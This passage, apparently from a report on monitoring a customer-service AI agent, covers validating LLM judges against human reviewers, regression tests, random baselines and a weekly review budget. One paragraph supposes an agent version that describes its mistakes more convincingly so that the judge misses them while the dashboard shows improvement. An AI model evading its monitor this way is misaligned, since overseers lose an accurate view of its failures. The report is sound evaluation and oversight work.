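so replacing a reviewer may increase disagreement by at most 10%. On the company's disputed refunds, reviewers fail 20% of transcripts and any two of them disagree on 12%. Chance alone would produce 32% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.32, or 0.625. The margin is about 0.04, and the judge has to keep alpha above roughly 0.59 by enough to rule out luck.

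In simulations with known right answers, the test passed 88% of judges that were better than the humans with 100 items, and 98% with 200. It passed fewer than 5% of worse judges. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on one collection of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a collection about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly.

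The test cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the reviewers, such as overlooking a tool result. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed overall, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. When people hardly agree, even random answers can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

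Reviewing 100 transcripts three times each would take the company's whole weekly budget. If it drew them from the pool at random, it could expect only two failures, far too few for a stable alpha. Flagged transcripts alone could not test the current judge either, because it gives them all the same label. The test is better suited to a narrower question, such as whether a new judge could take over one of three readings of disputed refunds. Since pass-or-fail labels need more items than labels with several categories, the company should plan for more than 100.

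### Regression tests from reviewed transcripts

To turn the $24 refund into a regression test, an engineer recreates the customer's request and the state of the payment system, runs the new version of the agent, and uses a few lines of code to check that it refunds $240. The transcript can also become a test for the judge, which should now label it a failure. The expected result of a test must come from a settled rule, so the unclear flight change should not become a test unless the company decides what the agent should do, such as ask which booking the customer means.

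OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) demonstrates a more automated version. An agent answers questions about a fictional company up for sale. It might, for example, report that a security certification is complete when the documents support only its first stage. People and a model comment on five runs, and software turns the comments into tests the team can rerun. Another program ranks possible changes to the agent's instructions and tools, and a coding agent can implement them. OpenAI suggests having a developer approve each change at first. The example shows how to connect the steps, but five runs on invented documents cannot show how much such a loop improves a real agent.

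The team has to remove customers' details from real transcripts before storing them as tests. hamel.dev advises checking that this editing preserves the behaviour under test. For example, if the fault is a mismatch between $24 and $240, replacing both amounts with "[amount]" removes the fault from the test.

### How the loop can go wrong

After each round, the team updates its priority scores with what reviewers found. If it has just confirmed several wrong refunds, it will search for more. Over time, the queue can fill up with failures the team already understands, while a new kind goes unnoticed. Suppose an update causes a fault in 200 of the 95,000 unflagged transcripts. Reviews of flagged transcripts will never find it. A random baseline that includes 114 unflagged transcripts a week has a 21% chance of catching one in any given week and a 91% chance over ten weeks. The team can free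 up reviews for this baseline by limiting how many it spends on each known fault, since reviewers don't need to read dozens of wrong refunds once a program can count them.

Regression tests gradually become a collection of hard cases. An agent that fails 30% of them might fail on only 2% of the pool, and its failure rate on the tests will change whenever someone adds one. The team should use the tests to decide whether a new version is safe to release, and the random baseline to estimate the failure rate. The tests also need ordinary transcripts that should pass, because a judge that flags everything would get a perfect score on a set of only failures. hamel.dev recommends running expensive tests less often once every version passes them. Cheap tests, such as the refund check, can run on every change.

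A judge can also influence the labels that are supposed to test it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels and made the model look significantly more accurate when scored against those labels. On the main set of quotes, labelling took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. Workers who saw suggestions were also more confident.

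Experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but the company has no reason to take the risk. Reviewers should see the judge's verdict only after they have submitted their own label. But Scout lets people enter a label beside either the plain transcript or the judge's result, and Meridian Labs calls the second option "very natural". That option is convenient for finding bugs in a judge, but labels collected that way should not count towards the judge's measured accuracy.

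A rule change can look like a change in the agent's behavior. If the company decides that "confirm the price" means "get the customer's agreement", the failure rate rises from 1.575% to 1.975% even though the agent behaves as before. For a few weeks after such a change, the team should report the rate under both versions of the rule. It also has to relabel older transcripts that the new rule affects before using them to tune or test the judge.

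A new version of the agent can mislead the team in a less obvious way. Suppose it makes as many mistakes as before but describes them more convincingly, so the judge catches 1,000 failures instead of 1,500. The number of flags falls from 5,000 to 4,500, which looks like an improvement on the dashboard. But the failure rate among unflagged transcripts has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. If the baseline includes 114 of these transcripts a week, reviewers would find only about 12 failures in ten weeks instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. The team therefore also needs faster warnings, such as checks against payment records and a comparison of transcripts from before and after the update. It should estimate the judge's sensitivity anew for each version of the agent or the judge, instead of adding to the old estimate.

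### A weekly cycle for 300 reviews

The company could divide its budget as follows. The sizes are suggestions, and the last column shows what has support and what is a matter of judgement.

| Part | Reviews | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the whole pool | 120 | Estimate the failure rate and find what the judge misses | The need for random selection follows from the mathematics; the number is judgement |
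| Prioritised: flagged transcripts, drawn at random | 100 | Find failures and measure false alarms | Some extra flagged reviews make the estimate more precise; going beyond that is judgement |
| Prioritised: transcripts on which models disagree | 20 | Find unclear rules | One study supports the method; the number is judgement |
| Overlap set: second reviews of 20 baseline and 20 flagged transcripts | 40 | Measure disagreement | Measuring disagreement requires repeat reviews; the number is judgement |
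| Extra reviews for ties, doubts and high stakes | 20 | Correct costly mistakes | Judgement |

On average, the baseline contains six flagged and 114 unflagged transcripts. If every label is right, the baseline and the 100 prioritised flagged transcripts together give a failure rate estimate with a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points. A simple random sample of 300 would give 0.80, and the most precise way to divide 240 first reviews would give 0.58. The team would find about 32 failures a week in the baseline and prioritised transcripts, compared with six in the simple random sample. The team would leave the 20 disputed transcripts out of the estimate because they come from a targeted search, so their selection probabilities are unknown.

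The week would then run like this:

1. On Monday, the team fixes the versions of the judge and the rubric, scores the pool, draws the samples and stores every selection probability.
2. Reviewers label transcripts in a shuffled queue, without seeing the judge's verdict or why the software chose a transcript.
3. A second reviewer checks every failure reported among the baseline's unflagged transcripts, which takes about three of the 20 extra reviews. Ties in the overlap set take another four or five.
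4. On Friday, the team calculates the weighted failure rate and adds the judge's hits and misses to a running total.
5. The team sends disputed rules to their owner, turns settled failures into tests and updates the priority scores. All changes take effect with Monday's draw, so that each week has one rubric and one judge.

After ten weeks, the team would have seen about six failures that the judge missed. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity would then have a standard error of about eight percentage points. That would be precise enough to show that the judge misses some failures, but not to distinguish a sensitivity of 76% from one of 85%.

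The 300 reviews fill all of the reviewers' 120 hours, which leaves no time for Friday's discussion. An hour's meeting of all three reviewers would take the time of seven or eight reviews, which are easiest to cut from the prioritised flagged transcripts. In the weeks after a new version of the agent, the team could also move 50 reviews from the prioritised transcripts to the baseline. This would lower the standard error to about 0.61 points, but the team would find about 18 failures a week instead of 32.
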